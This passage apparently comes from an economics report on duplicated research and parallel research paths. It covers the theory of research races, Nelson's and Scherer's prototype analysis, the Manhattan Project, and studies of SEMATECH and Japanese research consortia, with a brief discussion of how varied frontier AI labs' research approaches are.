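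Firms may also avoid a lot of duplication just by seeing what their rivals are working on. In *Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure* (Chatterjee and Evans, 2004), two firms repeatedly choose between two projects and can see each other's past choices. If the projects differ only in their chance of being the right one, the firms search efficiently without any agreement. If they also differ in cost, there can be too much duplication or too little.

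*Duplicative search* (Matros and Smirnov, 2016) models two rivals looking for treasure on an island. When the rivals cannot avoid searching the same places, they spend the treasure's whole expected value on the search. If the area is small enough, even a limited ability to coordinate lets them search all of it and keep some of the gain.

Firms may hide successes as well as failures. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms that can make an intermediate breakthrough, which speeds up the final invention, and must decide whether to disclose it. In the model, very large rewards for winning discourage disclosure and can slow innovation overall. So a bigger prize doesn't necessarily bring an invention sooner, even though it gives every firm more reason to spend.

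### Is repeated work useful?

Some repeated research is worth funding because the first result may be wrong. Akcigit and Liu assume that a firm that reaches a dead end knows this for certain. Suppose instead that one test in five wrongly makes a working approach look like a failure. A pool that relies on one test will abandon a working approach 20% of the time, but two independent tests will both be wrong only 4% of the time. Sharing therefore makes an error more harmful, because every member may act on it.

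The need to check results is a reason for a pool to repeat important experiments, but a weak defence of secret duplication. Two rivals who privately get the same result don't know that they agree, so neither becomes more confident. The industry benefits from the second test mainly when the first firm wrongly gave up on an approach and the second finds that it works. A joint body could get the same benefit by choosing which results to check and assigning each check to a team that hasn't seen the first team's code.

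Duplicated research may also train people. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued around 1990 that a firm's own research builds its absorptive capacity, meaning its ability to recognise and use what others discover. A lab that has never trained a large model might learn little from a rival's paper on how to do it. If so, some of the work that looks redundant is needed to learn from others, and a firm that closes its laboratory to rely on a partner's findings may lose the ability to use them.

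*Racing To Invest?* found that a drug company's research was more productive when its rivals had better results. That fits the idea that companies learn from each other, though the cause could also be that some fields offer everyone good opportunities. Either way, the finding doesn't show that companies have to repeat each other's experiments to learn. Researchers can gain the same skills by working in a joint laboratory and returning to their own companies, or by doing different experiments in the same field. The argument therefore applies mostly to ventures that buy finished results, and much less to those whose members' own researchers do the work.

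## When is it faster to keep several independent research paths?

Teams that take different approaches to a goal tend to reach it sooner than teams that all take the same one, as long as nobody knows beforehand which approach is best. If three approaches each have a 30% chance of working, independently of one another, three teams that each try a different one will all fail 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so at least one will succeed 66% of the time. If all three teams take the same approach, and it works for all of them or none, their chance of success is 30%.

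Variety also saves time when every approach would work in the end. Suppose a team on any of the three approaches has a constant success rate and needs six years on average to succeed. With one team on each approach, the rates add together, and the first success comes after two years on average. If all three teams work on one approach, the average wait depends on the duplication parameter λ. At λ = 0.5, three times as much research raises the success rate by only 73%, so the wait is about 3.5 years. At λ = 0.75, it is 2.6 years. The single approach is as fast as three separate ones only if λ is 1.

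Both examples compare three approaches with one, but a single organisation could run all three. A joint project that ran all three would also wait two years.

Concentrating is better when researchers know that one approach is much more promising. If the best approach takes one team three years on average and the other two take twelve years each, three separate teams still take two years. At λ = 0.5, a project that puts everybody on the best approach takes 1.7 years, or 1.6 if it keeps about a tenth of its research on the other two. In *Investment Tournaments*, Schwarz and Severinov show that in a broad range of problems, the best plan is to put everything into whichever option looks most promising at the time. In their problems, though, outside events change how much each option is worth, whereas a research team often has to work on an approach to find out how good it is.

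### How many approaches to fund

In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, criticised the Air Force for trying to specify whole weapon systems before development began. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, one of these economists, Nelson (1959), recommended running several projects in the early, cheap stages and choosing between them later. He thought this made most sense when the technical advance was large, nobody could tell which alternative was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

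His best-known example, from 1961, is a new fighter aircraft. Scherer (2011) works through it again in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40% chance of being good, in which case finishing the aircraft takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds one or more prototypes at the same time. If any of them is good, it finishes a good one. The last column of the table adds $1 million for every month the project takes.

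| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 at once | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |
| Up to 3, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Developing two prototypes is faster and cheaper than developing one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a bad design. A third costs a little more but is worth it if saving a month is worth $1 million.

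One more prototype helps only if all the earlier ones are bad and it is good. The nth prototype is therefore worth building if

p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × S > k

where p is the chance that a prototype is good, S is what a good one saves and k is what a prototype costs. Here S is $80 million, made up of $50 million in development costs and 30 months of delay. The third prototype brings an expected saving of $11.5 million for its $10 million, and the fourth only $6.9 million. RAND's research more generally found that the gains fall off quickly after three or four approaches, according to Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*.

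If a month's delay costs $5 million instead of $1 million, the rule gives five prototypes. At that delay cost, it gives seven if each prototype has a 10% chance of being good, and two if each has a 90% chance. Scherer reaches the same general conclusion, that more approaches are worth trying when success is worth more or when any one attempt is less likely to succeed. But a low chance of success isn't enough by itself, since with a 10% chance and a delay cost of $1 million a month, even a second prototype isn't worth its price.

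Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option in the table's last row, in which the Air Force builds one prototype and starts a second only if the first turns out badly. This is the cheapest plan in the table and the slowest. It beats building two prototypes at once unless a month's delay costs more than about $510,000. A joint project with no rival is in less of a hurry, so it could sensibly try approaches one at a time and finish the aircraft 19 months later than it would with three at once.

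Trying several approaches in each of several rounds is often better than trying them all at once or one at a time. In one of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success, and the aim is a 95% chance of at least one success within six rounds. The cheapest schedule runs 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 projects, because an early success makes the larger later rounds unnecessary. The case for running projects in sequence is stronger if researchers learn from failed ones. Running them at the same time makes more sense if teams learn from each other as they work, which would probably be easier in a joint project than among secretive rivals.

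### Approaches that fail together

Three approaches are worth less than they seem if they depend on the same unknown. Suppose that in the first example, there is a 50% chance that a shared assumption makes all three succeed or fail together. The chance that at least one works then falls from 66% to 48%, which is lower than the 51% chance with two independent approaches.

Scherer notes that one organisation can run many trials with little variety among them if it prefers certain broad technical approaches. A joint project with a dozen teams could therefore still have little variety if the same committee chose them all. But separate companies can also make similar choices, because their researchers read the same papers and move between employers.

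### Do rivals choose different approaches?

Rivals may prefer a popular approach even when a different one would raise the chance of success. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of $100 million. The popular approach has a 30% chance of working. If both firms take it, they succeed or fail together, and if they succeed, each has an even chance of winning the prize. Each firm's expected winnings are therefore $15 million. An unusual approach has an independent 15% chance of working.

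If one firm switched to the unusual approach, the chance of at least one success would rise from 30% to 40.5%. But that firm's expected prize would fall to $12.75 million, while its rival's would rise to $27.75 million, so the firm doesn't switch. A joint owner of both firms would switch one of them, because the total expected prize would rise from $30 million to $40.5 million.

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) describe this effect in a more general model in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*. A firm that moves away from its rival's approach makes it more likely that the rival succeeds when the firm fails. That benefits society and the rival, but the firm gets nothing for it. They tentatively conclude that competing teams choose projects that are too similar.

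Their conclusion depends on the assumption that unusual approaches cost more or succeed less often. In the example, a firm would switch on its own if the unusual approach had more than about an 18% chance of success. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that similarity between projects doesn't in itself matter to firms or to society, but that their interests differ over how much risk to take. Whether rivals take too much risk or too little is also unsettled. Dasgupta and Maskin found that they often take too much, whereas Dasgupta and Stiglitz had warned that they may take too little.

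A joint owner could correct this crowding, but in Letina's model a merger reduces the variety of approaches tried. In the same model, more intense competition leads firms to try more approaches and duplicate each other less. In the earlier version of Letina's paper, adding firms never reduces variety or duplication. Dasgupta and Maskin compare rivals with the best choice for society. Their results are consistent with Letina's because rivals can try too few approaches by that standard and still try more than a merged firm would.

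Joint control has better effects in some other models. Denicolò and Polo point out in *Duplicative Research, Mergers and Innovation* that a merged firm doesn't have to fund both of its laboratories equally. A merger can therefore increase innovation by ending duplication, and is more likely to do so when the two firms' projects are highly correlated. Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar (2019) found in *Mergers and Innovation Portfolios* that a merger moves investment from the most profitable project to the alternative, which would increase variety if both firms had crowded onto the profitable one. So pooling seems most useful when rivals are already doing similar research, and most harmful when they disagree about which approach to pursue.

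The main advantage of separate firms may be that they can act on different beliefs without persuading a common board. In *Some Features of Research by Economists on Technological Change*, Nelson (2012) recalls a conference about fifty years earlier at which several economists called parallel efforts an important feature of market competition. They observed that inventors and firms placed quite different bets, often with great confidence, and that it was very hard to predict who would win. But *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* describes how too many firms can enter a field and together discover more than is worth the cost.

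### Several paths inside one project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was one organisation that deliberately pursued several approaches at once. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which is very hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which was almost unknown. In May 1942 the project's leaders had five methods of producing bomb material, each expected to cost about $100 million. Lenfle reports that James Conant, one of those leaders, warned that dropping some of the methods might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

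He had good reason to worry. According to Scherer, the ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were one of the two favourites in December 1941, but they proved unworkable at the time, and the project cancelled the plant eleven months later.

A backup design later saved the plutonium programme. The Los Alamos laboratory planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another with a gun, while a small group also worked on implosion, in which explosives crush a plutonium core from all sides. In 1944, measurements of the first plutonium from a reactor showed that a gun would be too slow, because the reaction would start before the pieces met. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganised it around implosion within two weeks. A company whose own approach had failed could not have taken over a competitor's research so quickly.

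The project also had trouble with uranium, because none of its methods enriched the uranium enough. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using another method, thermal diffusion, just for the first step. The project built a thermal diffusion plant and fed the slightly enriched uranium into its other plants. By 1945 the project was using three methods in sequence. Lenfle concludes that managers of parallel approaches can combine them or add new ones, as well as choose between them.

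Joint control made it easy to connect the methods, but the one the Manhattan Project lacked, thermal diffusion, came from outside. The project had rejected it at the start as less promising, while the physicist Philip Abelson kept working on it independently for the Navy. A joint project that runs several approaches can still drop one that it later needs, and it benefits if someone outside has kept working on that approach.

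Fear that Germany would build a bomb first was a major reason for this willingness to pay for backups. Leslie Groves, who directed the project, held that time mattered more than money. Lenfle thinks that without this urgency, the project would probably have done more basic research before development, and the bomb would have come years later. The Manhattan Project is therefore a weaker precedent for a pool that includes every serious competitor, because such a pool would have no rival to fear.

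### Variety in AI research

Frontier labs take broadly similar approaches. They build large language models on the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. By the end of February 2025, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had released models that did something similar.

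Once one lab has shown that an approach works, the others have good reason to adopt it, so such convergence doesn't prove that the labs crowd together too much. Dasgupta and Maskin make a similar point about science, where separate teams often make the same discovery. Some duplication is to be expected even when teams spread their efforts well, so the question is whether there is too much. Crowding would do more harm if every lab ignored the same unproven alternatives, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they do while the labs keep their research secret.

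A 2020 study by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found that the diversity of topics in AI papers had stopped growing, and that research involving companies was less varied than university research. The study is older than the current generation of models and covers only what companies chose to publish, so it is fairly weak evidence about frontier labs today.

Neural networks were a minority approach to computer vision until 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto entered one in ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, had supported a programme on neural networks since 2004. A university and a patient funder sustained this work, and rivalry between large companies had little to do with it. People remember this example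 because the approach succeeded, but many other minority approaches failed.

Nelson's conditions suggest that AI labs should try many approaches when small experiments reliably predict what will work in a large model. A lab can then test many ideas for a fraction of the cost of a full training run. If ideas can be judged only at large scale, each path is expensive and few labs can afford more than one. Three labs that each have enough chips for one large test can run three between them. Pooling the chips wouldn't provide enough for a fourth, but it would let the labs make sure that each test was of a different idea.

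## What did SEMATECH do to research spending and to the pace of chip technology?

SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers, probably led its members to spend somewhat less on research. It may also have helped the chip industry bring out new generations of technology faster, but nobody has managed to separate its effect from that of competition.

### How SEMATECH worked

American chipmakers lost much of the world market to Japanese companies in the early 1980s, after Japan had run a chip research consortium. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, called this a possible danger to national security. Fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, then formed SEMATECH (short for semiconductor manufacturing technology). Congress had relaxed antitrust law for joint research in 1984, and it now let the Defense Department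 pay up to $100 million a year, about half of the consortium's budget. The members reportedly accounted for at least 75% of the US industry's chip sales (Flamm and Wang, 2003, *SEMATECH Revisited*).

The members paid the other half. Each owed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). These limits favoured large companies. A firm with $50 million in chip sales paid 2%, while one with $3 billion paid 0.5%. Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, who worked at its site in Austin, Texas, for six months to two and a half years.

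SEMATECH was a research joint venture, not a research cartel. It sold no chips and did not limit its members' own research, and the members kept competing for customers. Intel co-founder Robert Noyce was its first chief executive. Equipment suppliers had a seat on the board, and from 1989 an executive council approved every project. Members could leave with two years' notice.

### From manufacturing processes to equipment

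SEMATECH originally planned to develop manufacturing processes in its own factory and pass them on to its members. Its first target was to make two kinds of memory chip at factory scale, with features 0.8 microns (millionths of a metre) wide, according to the government's Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989).

By the end of 1989, SEMATECH's main concern was helping American suppliers improve the equipment and materials that chipmakers buy. It spent 20% of its 1988 budget and 30% of its 1989 budget on projects by outside companies, and planned to spend 53% in 1990, or $137 million out of $260 million. These figures come from *SEMATECH 1990*, a report to Congress (Mayer 1990).

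Mayer also describes a division among the members that helps to explain the change. The largest ones already had advanced processes, while the smaller ones hoped to get them from SEMATECH. A large member that shared its best process would probably have given away more than it received. The members could agree more easily on improving equipment, because they all needed it and it gave none of them an advantage over the others. They also had a common reason to want strong American suppliers, since chipmakers reported that several Japanese firms had delayed deliveries of advanced equipment to American customers by two years or more.

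In one project, SEMATECH planned to buy 15 to 20 circuit-printing machines from GCA, an American supplier that had almost lost SEMATECH's members as customers. It would lend the machines to at least five members, which would use them on their own production lines, compare them with foreign machines and share any improvements.

SEMATECH lost some members over its new direction. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris did the same a year later. They complained that the consortium had turned from developing processes for advanced chips to giving cash grants to equipment companies. Outsiders, however, began to benefit more. At first, suppliers had to wait a year before selling non-members equipment developed with SEMATECH's help. The consortium suspended that rule in late 1991, and from then on members only had the option of getting new machines six to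 nine months before everyone else.

### Did members spend less on research?

Irwin and Klenow considered two hypotheses about SEMATECH's purpose. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, it made members pay for research with large spillovers that each would otherwise neglect, so their research spending could rise by as much as 1% of sales, the size of their dues. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, it reduced duplicated research, so members could spend less.

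In theory, sharing research could save members a lot of money. Suppose 14 members of equal size each pay dues of 1% of their sales, and the government matches the total. SEMATECH's budget then equals 28% of one member's sales, and every member gets the results. If each dollar of that budget replaces ten cents of a member's own research, the member can cut its own research by 2.8% of sales. Including the 1% dues, its total research spending falls by 1.8% of sales.

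Irwin and Klenow used Compustat, a database of company finances, to examine the 1970–1993 annual accounts of 71 US companies whose main business was semiconductors. The sample included only six of the 14 SEMATECH members, because companies such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard mainly sold other things. The members' research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while non-members' spending rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%.

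That comparison could mislead, because new companies that did a lot of research may have joined the industry in the 1980s. Irwin and Klenow therefore estimated how much a company's research spending, as a share of sales, changed while it belonged to SEMATECH. They allowed for the company's usual share, its spending the year before, its age, and whatever affected the whole industry that year. In their published estimates, the share fell by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.6.

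The SEMATECH members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991 and spent $2.2 billion on research. Assuming that SEMATECH lowered members' research spending by 1.4 percentage points of sales, Irwin and Klenow calculated that the members would have spent about $300 million more without it. This was about 9% of research spending by all companies in the sample.

Some of that fall may have had nothing to do with duplication. The members' accounts include their dues but not the government's contribution of up to $100 million a year. If public money replaced private money, that substitution could account for as much as a third of the $300 million. Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 past and present members what SEMATECH had done to their research spending. Only five replied. Three reported no effect, and two said it had let them spend less.

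Members' profits rose by 5 to 7% of sales, or 2 to 5% of assets, compared with non-members. Irwin and Klenow consider this broadly consistent with savings on research, but savings of 1 or 2% of sales are too small to explain most of the increase. For the industry's recovery, they point to a weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and the growing importance of microprocessors compared with memory chips.

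They found no clear effect on investment. Their estimates of SEMATECH's effect on annual growth in output per worker range from a decrease of 0.4 percentage points to an increase of 5.8, with standard errors of around four or five points. The data therefore can't show whether SEMATECH made its members more productive.

### Less duplication, or just less research?

Lower spending fits the sharing hypothesis better than the commitment hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the technology advanced faster. In Irwin and Klenow's version of the sharing hypothesis, each member ends up with the same amount of useful research as before and pays less for it, so even if they are right, SEMATECH made progress cheaper without speeding it up.

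Flamm and Wang doubt that one can infer SEMATECH's purpose from the fall in spending. They note that a joint budget can reduce research when spillovers are low, as in the 1988 model, so lower spending doesn't rule out commitment as the purpose, and that sharing can increase research when the shared work makes other projects worthwhile.

Suppose two companies could each earn $40 million from their own product, but each would have to spend $30 million on the same preliminary work and $20 million on its own design. Neither would go ahead alone. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $35 million and makes a profit, and total research spending rises from nothing to $70 million. Cheaper research may also attract new companies to the industry, and their research adds to the total.

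Flamm and Wang's reanalysis, published by the National Academies, also found errors in the original results. Irwin and Klenow had swapped their estimates for research as a share of sales and as a share of assets, and had reported one estimate at 100 times its correct value. The table gives SEMATECH's estimated effect on members' research, in percentage points of sales, with standard errors in brackets.

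| Estimate | All companies count equally | Larger companies count more |
|---|---|---|
| Irwin and Klenow, after undoing the swap | −1.04 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.45) |
| Flamm and Wang, same companies and years | −0.01 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.52) |
| Same years, only companies that manufacture integrated circuits | −0.68 (0.71) | −1.52 (0.55) |
| More of these manufacturers, and years up to 1998 | −3.96 (5.04) | −2.25 (0.69) |

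The fall in spending is clear only in estimates that give larger companies more weight. Flamm and Wang call Irwin and Klenow's effect "small and marginally statistically significant". That is more cautious than the published figures suggest, but it seems fair after the corrections. The estimates changed a lot when Flamm and Wang used other methods or groups of companies. They conclude that SEMATECH somewhat reduced its members' research spending, to the extent that this kind of analysis can be trusted.

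Selection is also a problem, because companies chose whether to join. Irwin and Klenow's method allows for lasting differences between companies, but not for changes that members would have made anyway. They tried to correct for this by using company size to predict membership, but size predicted it poorly. Non-members are an imperfect comparison too. If SEMATECH led them to spend more to keep up, members would appear to have cut back even if they hadn't.

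Two of the six members in the sample, LSI Logic and Micron, left SEMATECH and may have gained less from it than most members. The sample also leaves out companies that made both chips and the computers that used them, and these may have gained the most. Flamm and Wang cite research by John Horrigan, who found that SEMATECH's technical announcements strongly raised the share prices of such companies but did little for the share prices of companies like Intel that mainly made chips.

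Studies of individual projects are more favourable. *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration* (Link, Teece and Finan, 1996) calculated the rate of return that members earned on a sample of projects completed by April 1993. It relied on the members' own estimates and counted a benefit as zero if a company couldn't put a figure on it, so it probably underestimated the return. It did not measure total research spending or benefits to non-members. Intel believed that better manufacturing had saved it $200–300 million, for contributions of about $17 million a year. But a company can earn a high return on a project even if it would have made the same improvement on its own a year later.

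### Did chip technology advance faster?

Engineers name each generation of chip technology after the width of its smallest features, in nanometres (billionths of a metre). Going from 350 to 250 nanometres roughly doubles the number of transistors that fit in a given area. From the 1960s to the early 1990s, a new generation arrived about every three years. The 250-nanometre generation arrived in 1997, two years after the previous one, and the 180-nanometre generation followed in 1999. If each generation doubles the number of transistors in a given area, that number grows 16-fold over 12 years at three-year intervals and 64-fold at two-year intervals.

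The interval between chip generations is a clearer measure of speed than Moore's law, the forecast of how fast chips improve. Versions of the law have put the doubling time at one year, 18 months and two years (Mollick, 2006).

SEMATECH's 1992 strategy, under its new chief executive William Spencer, aimed to bring new generations of chip technology into members' factories every two years instead of three. According to Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, an essential part of this strategy was the technology roadmap, a joint plan of what the industry would need for each future generation and when.

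Chipmakers need many new machines and materials for each generation of chips, and they buy them from many suppliers. A better machine for printing circuits is of little use until the materials, etching and measuring equipment are ready too. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes how about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in November 1992 to work out a 15-year plan, or roadmap. The industry published it free worldwide. The roadmap gave all the suppliers the same target date and directed research to any missing piece that could delay the whole generation.

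Flamm concludes that the roadmap appears to have sped up innovation. He helped shape US policy on SEMATECH as a government official, so he is not a neutral observer, but he doesn't claim that the roadmap was the only cause.

The dates only partly support his conclusion. The 1992 roadmap scheduled the 180-nanometre generation for 2001, two years later than it arrived, and the 1994 edition still used three-year intervals. The two-year interval entered the roadmap in 1997, when a generation had already arrived early. The published timetable therefore can't have started the acceleration, though SEMATECH's own two-year goal and its work with suppliers may have. According to the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), Spencer himself said the reason for choosing two years was not obvious. As far as he could tell, a group of companies had discussed it, decided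 it was possible and therefore thought it desirable.

Competition is the main rival explanation for the faster pace. Flamm accepts that competitive pressure was growing worldwide and that faster development was a logical response. Because the industry sped up everywhere, there are no unaffected companies to compare with SEMATECH's members. Some of the acceleration may also have come from unexpected technical progress. Spencer reported that engineers had learned to print finer lines with the same wavelength of light, which people had thought impossible.

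Coordination and competition may have worked together. A company that knows when its rivals expect to have the next generation also knows when it will fall behind. Companies repeatedly called for a return to three-year intervals between generations, which would have been more profitable because each generation costs so much to develop. They had not managed it by the time of Flamm's paper, because no company wanted to slow down while its rivals might keep going. The roadmap seems to have made it easier for the industry to speed up together, but not to slow down.

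The shorter interval caused only part of the progress in chips. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by about 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and about 62% a year from 1995 to 1999. Flamm estimates that cheaper manufacturing caused roughly half of the fall in the late 1990s, and that the shorter interval caused between a sixth and a third of that half, which would be about 8–17% of the whole fall. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because smaller transistors can also be faster.

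### After the subsidy

SEMATECH announced in 1994 that it would give up its federal subsidy, which ended in 1996. Its members then paid more than before. Flamm and Wang consider this the only certain evidence of its value, because companies that could have left kept paying.

SEMATECH also stopped being purely American. It turned away applicants with Japanese owners in its early years, but in 1995 it began working with foreign companies on equipment for larger silicon wafers, and in 1999 it reorganised as International SEMATECH. Industry associations in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined the American one in producing the roadmap. At SEMATECH's 25th anniversary, its members and partners represented about half of the world's chip production, according to gasworld's *SEMATECH Celebrates 25 Years*.

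### Which channels were at work?

Of the five channels through which cooperation can affect speed, reduced duplication has the best evidence in SEMATECH's case, though nobody knows how much it saved. There is weaker evidence that SEMATECH got companies to pay for research that also benefited others. Its members funded better equipment that outsiders could eventually buy, and they kept paying when the subsidy ended. But no study has found that their total research spending rose as a result.

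There is little sign that members used SEMATECH to hold back research. SEMATECH had no power over its members' own budgets, and the industry couldn't agree to slow down even when many companies wanted to.

Mayer thought no single member could achieve a secure American supply of equipment. But the largest companies could probably have afforded much of SEMATECH's work on their own, since the six members in the 1991 sample spent about ten times its budget on research.

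SEMATECH's effect on research into parallel technical paths is unknown. About 80% of its research money went to projects due to give usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. SEMATECH relied mainly on printing circuits with light, although Mayer noted that X-rays or electron beams might replace it by the end of the 1990s. This choice worked out well because light-based printing kept improving. The 1992 roadmap also covered only mainstream silicon technology. Nobody can tell what the industry would have found if it had spread its research more widely.

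If the roadmap did speed up the industry, it probably did so by getting many suppliers to finish their work at the same time, which is not one of the five channels. Frontier labs do much of their research in-house, so they may have less to gain from this kind of coordination, except with their chip and data centre suppliers.

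## What do other research consortia and joint public projects show?

Companies in research consortia seem to get slightly more out of their research than they would alone. Simple comparisons between members and other companies suggest much larger gains, but probably mostly because strong companies are more likely to join. Joint public projects such as CERN have paid for machines that no member would have bought alone, though some of these projects have been very slow.

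### A small gain in Japan

In *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, Mariko Sakakibara counted 237 research consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1959 and 1992, with 1,171 member companies. The government had cut its subsidies to individual firms, and a firm that wanted a large subsidy had to form a consortium.

Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002), in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, studied about 145 consortia formed between 1980 and 1992. Japanese patent officials matched each consortium's goals to patent classes. The economists counted members' patents in those classes before, during and after the project, and compared the counts with those of similar companies outside it. They also ran the comparison with US patents, because a Japanese company would probably seek US patents only for its more promising ideas.

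In the year a consortium began, its members applied for about 60% more patents in the target field than outsiders did, after allowing for earlier patents and research budgets. A consortium can hardly produce that many inventions in its first year, so most of this gap probably had other causes. When Branstetter and Sakakibara also allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gain fell to about 5%, measured in US patents. If patents are a fair measure of progress, a 5% gain would shorten a ten-year programme to about nine and a half years.

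Members' lead over outsiders shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when many consortia were ending, and then grew again. Until 1990, the government often gave the patents from joint research to the consortium rather than to its members. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies therefore held back useful discoveries until they could patent them in their own names. Companies may also have needed time to build on what they had learned.

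Consortia did better when their members already worked on similar technology. Branstetter and Sakakibara treat this similarity as a sign of how much the members could learn from each other, and measured it by comparing the companies' patents on a scale from 0 to 1. In one estimate, consortia that scored 0.2 higher brought their members about 14% more US patents. The result held in their strictest test, which controlled for lasting differences between companies and between consortia.

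Their evidence on competition is weaker. Members that sold in the same markets tended to gain less, as Katz's theory predicts, but the effect wasn't statistically significant in the strictest test and changed direction in a smaller sample.

The data for that smaller sample came from a survey in which research managers described their consortia. Projects that managers rated as noticeably more basic led to about a third more patents. Centralised management made no clear difference. Bigger budgets didn't help much either, which Branstetter and Sakakibara take as a sign that a consortium's design matters more than its funding. But they had to assume that members shared each budget equally, and such rough data can hide a real effect.

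### Do consortia make companies spend more?

SEMATECH's members probably cut their research spending, but *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997) found that Japanese companies that often joined consortia raised theirs. Their research also became more productive, with each additional project a year raising the number of patents per dollar of research by 4–8%.

Consortia may have led companies to do more research of their own. Japanese members usually set up in-house groups to absorb the results, and when a consortium's technology looked commercially promising, they often ran a parallel programme on it. The consortia didn't remove all duplication and may have added some. Branstetter and Sakakibara couldn't measure these parallel programmes, so part of the apparent gain from cooperation may have come from the companies' extra research.

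In a study of 267 Japanese firms over 13 years, Mariko Sakakibara found that companies raised their research spending more when their partners in research consortia had different technical knowledge and were in different lines of business. Such partners had more to learn from each other and less reason to fear each other as competitors. But having partners with similar technology was associated with more patents. Frontier labs have similar technology but compete for the same customers, so these findings give no clear prediction for them.

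Mariko Sakakibara reports that, as in Japan, companies in US consortia sponsored by the Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program became more productive in research, especially when their technologies were similar.

In Europe the results vary by programme. *Research Joint Ventures and firm level performance* (2002) found that companies in EUREKA, a European programme for joint research, had higher output per worker and higher profit margins, while companies in the European Union's Framework Programmes showed no clear pattern. *Measuring the economic impact of research joint ventures*, however, found that cooperation raised the technological capacity of Spanish participants in the Framework Programmes, measured by the intangible assets in their accounts.

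These studies have the same selection problem as studies of SEMATECH, and governments also chose which companies to admit. Marín, Siotis and Hernán found in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Determinants of Research Joint Venture Formation* that European firms in research-intensive sectors were more likely to form joint ventures. In Japan, firms with strong research and experience of earlier consortia joined more often.

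Even a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Suppose a company joins a battery consortium just after its own researchers have made a promising discovery. Its patents rise by 20%, as they would have without the consortium, while other companies' patents rise by 5%. A study comparing the two increases would wrongly attribute the 15-percentage-point difference to the consortium.

Aguiar and Gagnepain tried to avoid this problem by using differences in the funding the European Union offered each industry between 1998 and 2002. The EU set those amounts for social and economic reasons, not according to which technologies looked promising, so they could affect who joined without reflecting a company's prospects. They estimated that taking part raised output per worker by at least 44% but hardly affected profit margins. That is a surprisingly large effect for a research project, and the estimate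 would be too high if the industries offered more money were about to become more productive for other reasons. Output per worker is also a poor guide to how soon an invention arrives.

### The VLSI and Fifth Generation projects

Japan's VLSI and Fifth Generation projects each brought researchers from competing companies together in one laboratory. The VLSI project, Japan's best-known success in joint research, developed ways to make very large-scale integrated circuits, which are chips with far more components than earlier ones. The Fifth Generation project, the best-known disappointment, tried to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence.

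| | VLSI | Fifth Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1976–80 | 1982–92 |
| Total cost | About ¥70 billion | About ¥54 billion |
| Average cost per year | ¥17.5 billion | ¥5.4 billion |
| Researchers in the joint laboratory | About 100 | About 100 |
| Target | Catch up with IBM's next computers | Leap ahead of existing computers |

None of the five companies in the VLSI project wanted a joint laboratory. Kiyonori Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, describes how the ruling party pushed them into it because IBM was reportedly planning a powerful new computer. The government lent about 43% of the project's funding without interest. The companies took about a year to choose research topics and half a year to agree on a site. Masato Nebashi, the managing director, later said he spent the four years drinking with the researchers as often as he could, to hear their complaints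 and get them talking to each other.

The project developed three kinds of machine for drawing fine circuit patterns with electron beams. It also produced more than 1,000 patent applications, though only 16% were for joint inventions by people from different companies. Its laboratory director, Yasuo Tarui, thought Japan had caught up with IBM. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* reports his explanation that the laboratory worked on basic problems all the companies shared and left out chip design, which was closer to their products. The laboratory also kept some variety by having three of its six teams work on finer circuits, each under a leader from a different company.

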